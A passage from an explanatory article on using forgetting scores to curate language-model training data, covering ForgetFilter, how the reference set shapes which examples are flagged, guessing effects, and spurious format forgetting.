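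ForgetFilter does the opposite, deleting the examples a model forgets while it trains on safe answers. The same abusive reply could be easy to forget in one setting but well supported in the other. The examples that a forgetting score flags therefore depend on the reference set, as the following cases show.

| Data in the second stage | What the model forgets | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the film reviews | Wrong labels, probably planted | Correct them |
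| Other half of the horses and planes | Correct images that contradict the background | Keep them and collect more |
| Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Delete them |
| Customer data, some of it harmful | Safe answers | Train on them more |

Disagreement with the reference set explains only part of the forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' film-review runs, the model still forgot about half as many safe answers when the customer data contained nothing harmful as when it did, even though a review labelled "positive" doesn't contradict a refusal to help with a crime. Some answers seem to be easily forgotten under almost any further training. For example, Zhao and colleagues' model forgot toxic text even while training on more of it.

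### What counts as forgetting in generated text

A model that never knew an answer can still appear to forget it. By the formula above, a model that guesses between two labels at each of 20 checks has 4.75 forgetting events on average, the same as the ambiguous photograph. With ten labels, the average is 1.71. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing works for a total over many questions, but it can't show which individual changes were guesses, which an engineer needs to know before deleting an example.

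Guessing matters much less in free-form text, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long answer by chance. But it is difficult to decide when two different wordings amount to the same answer. Word overlap is only a rough guide, and a language model judge may accept a subtly wrong answer. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by asking only whether an answer is harmful, but their count misses cases where a clear refusal turns into a vague one.

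A model may also lose the format of a task while keeping the knowledge, which is called spurious forgetting. Suppose a model has learned to answer 1 if a question can stand alone and 0 if it can't. After further training on ordinary conversations, it replies "Yes, this question makes sense by itself". A program that checks for the digit 1 would record the example as forgotten, even though the answer is right. Hanafi and colleagues reduce this risk by converting the model's output to the expected labels before comparing them.

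Format loss tends to affect many examples at once, whereas a wrong label or an unusual case affects one example or a small group. If the model seems to forget half of a dataset between two checks, an engineer should read some of the outputs before trusting the ranking. The engineer can also give the model a few solved examples in the prompt and ask again. If the right answers return, the model had mostly lost the format, and its forgetting record is weak evidence of the quality of the data.
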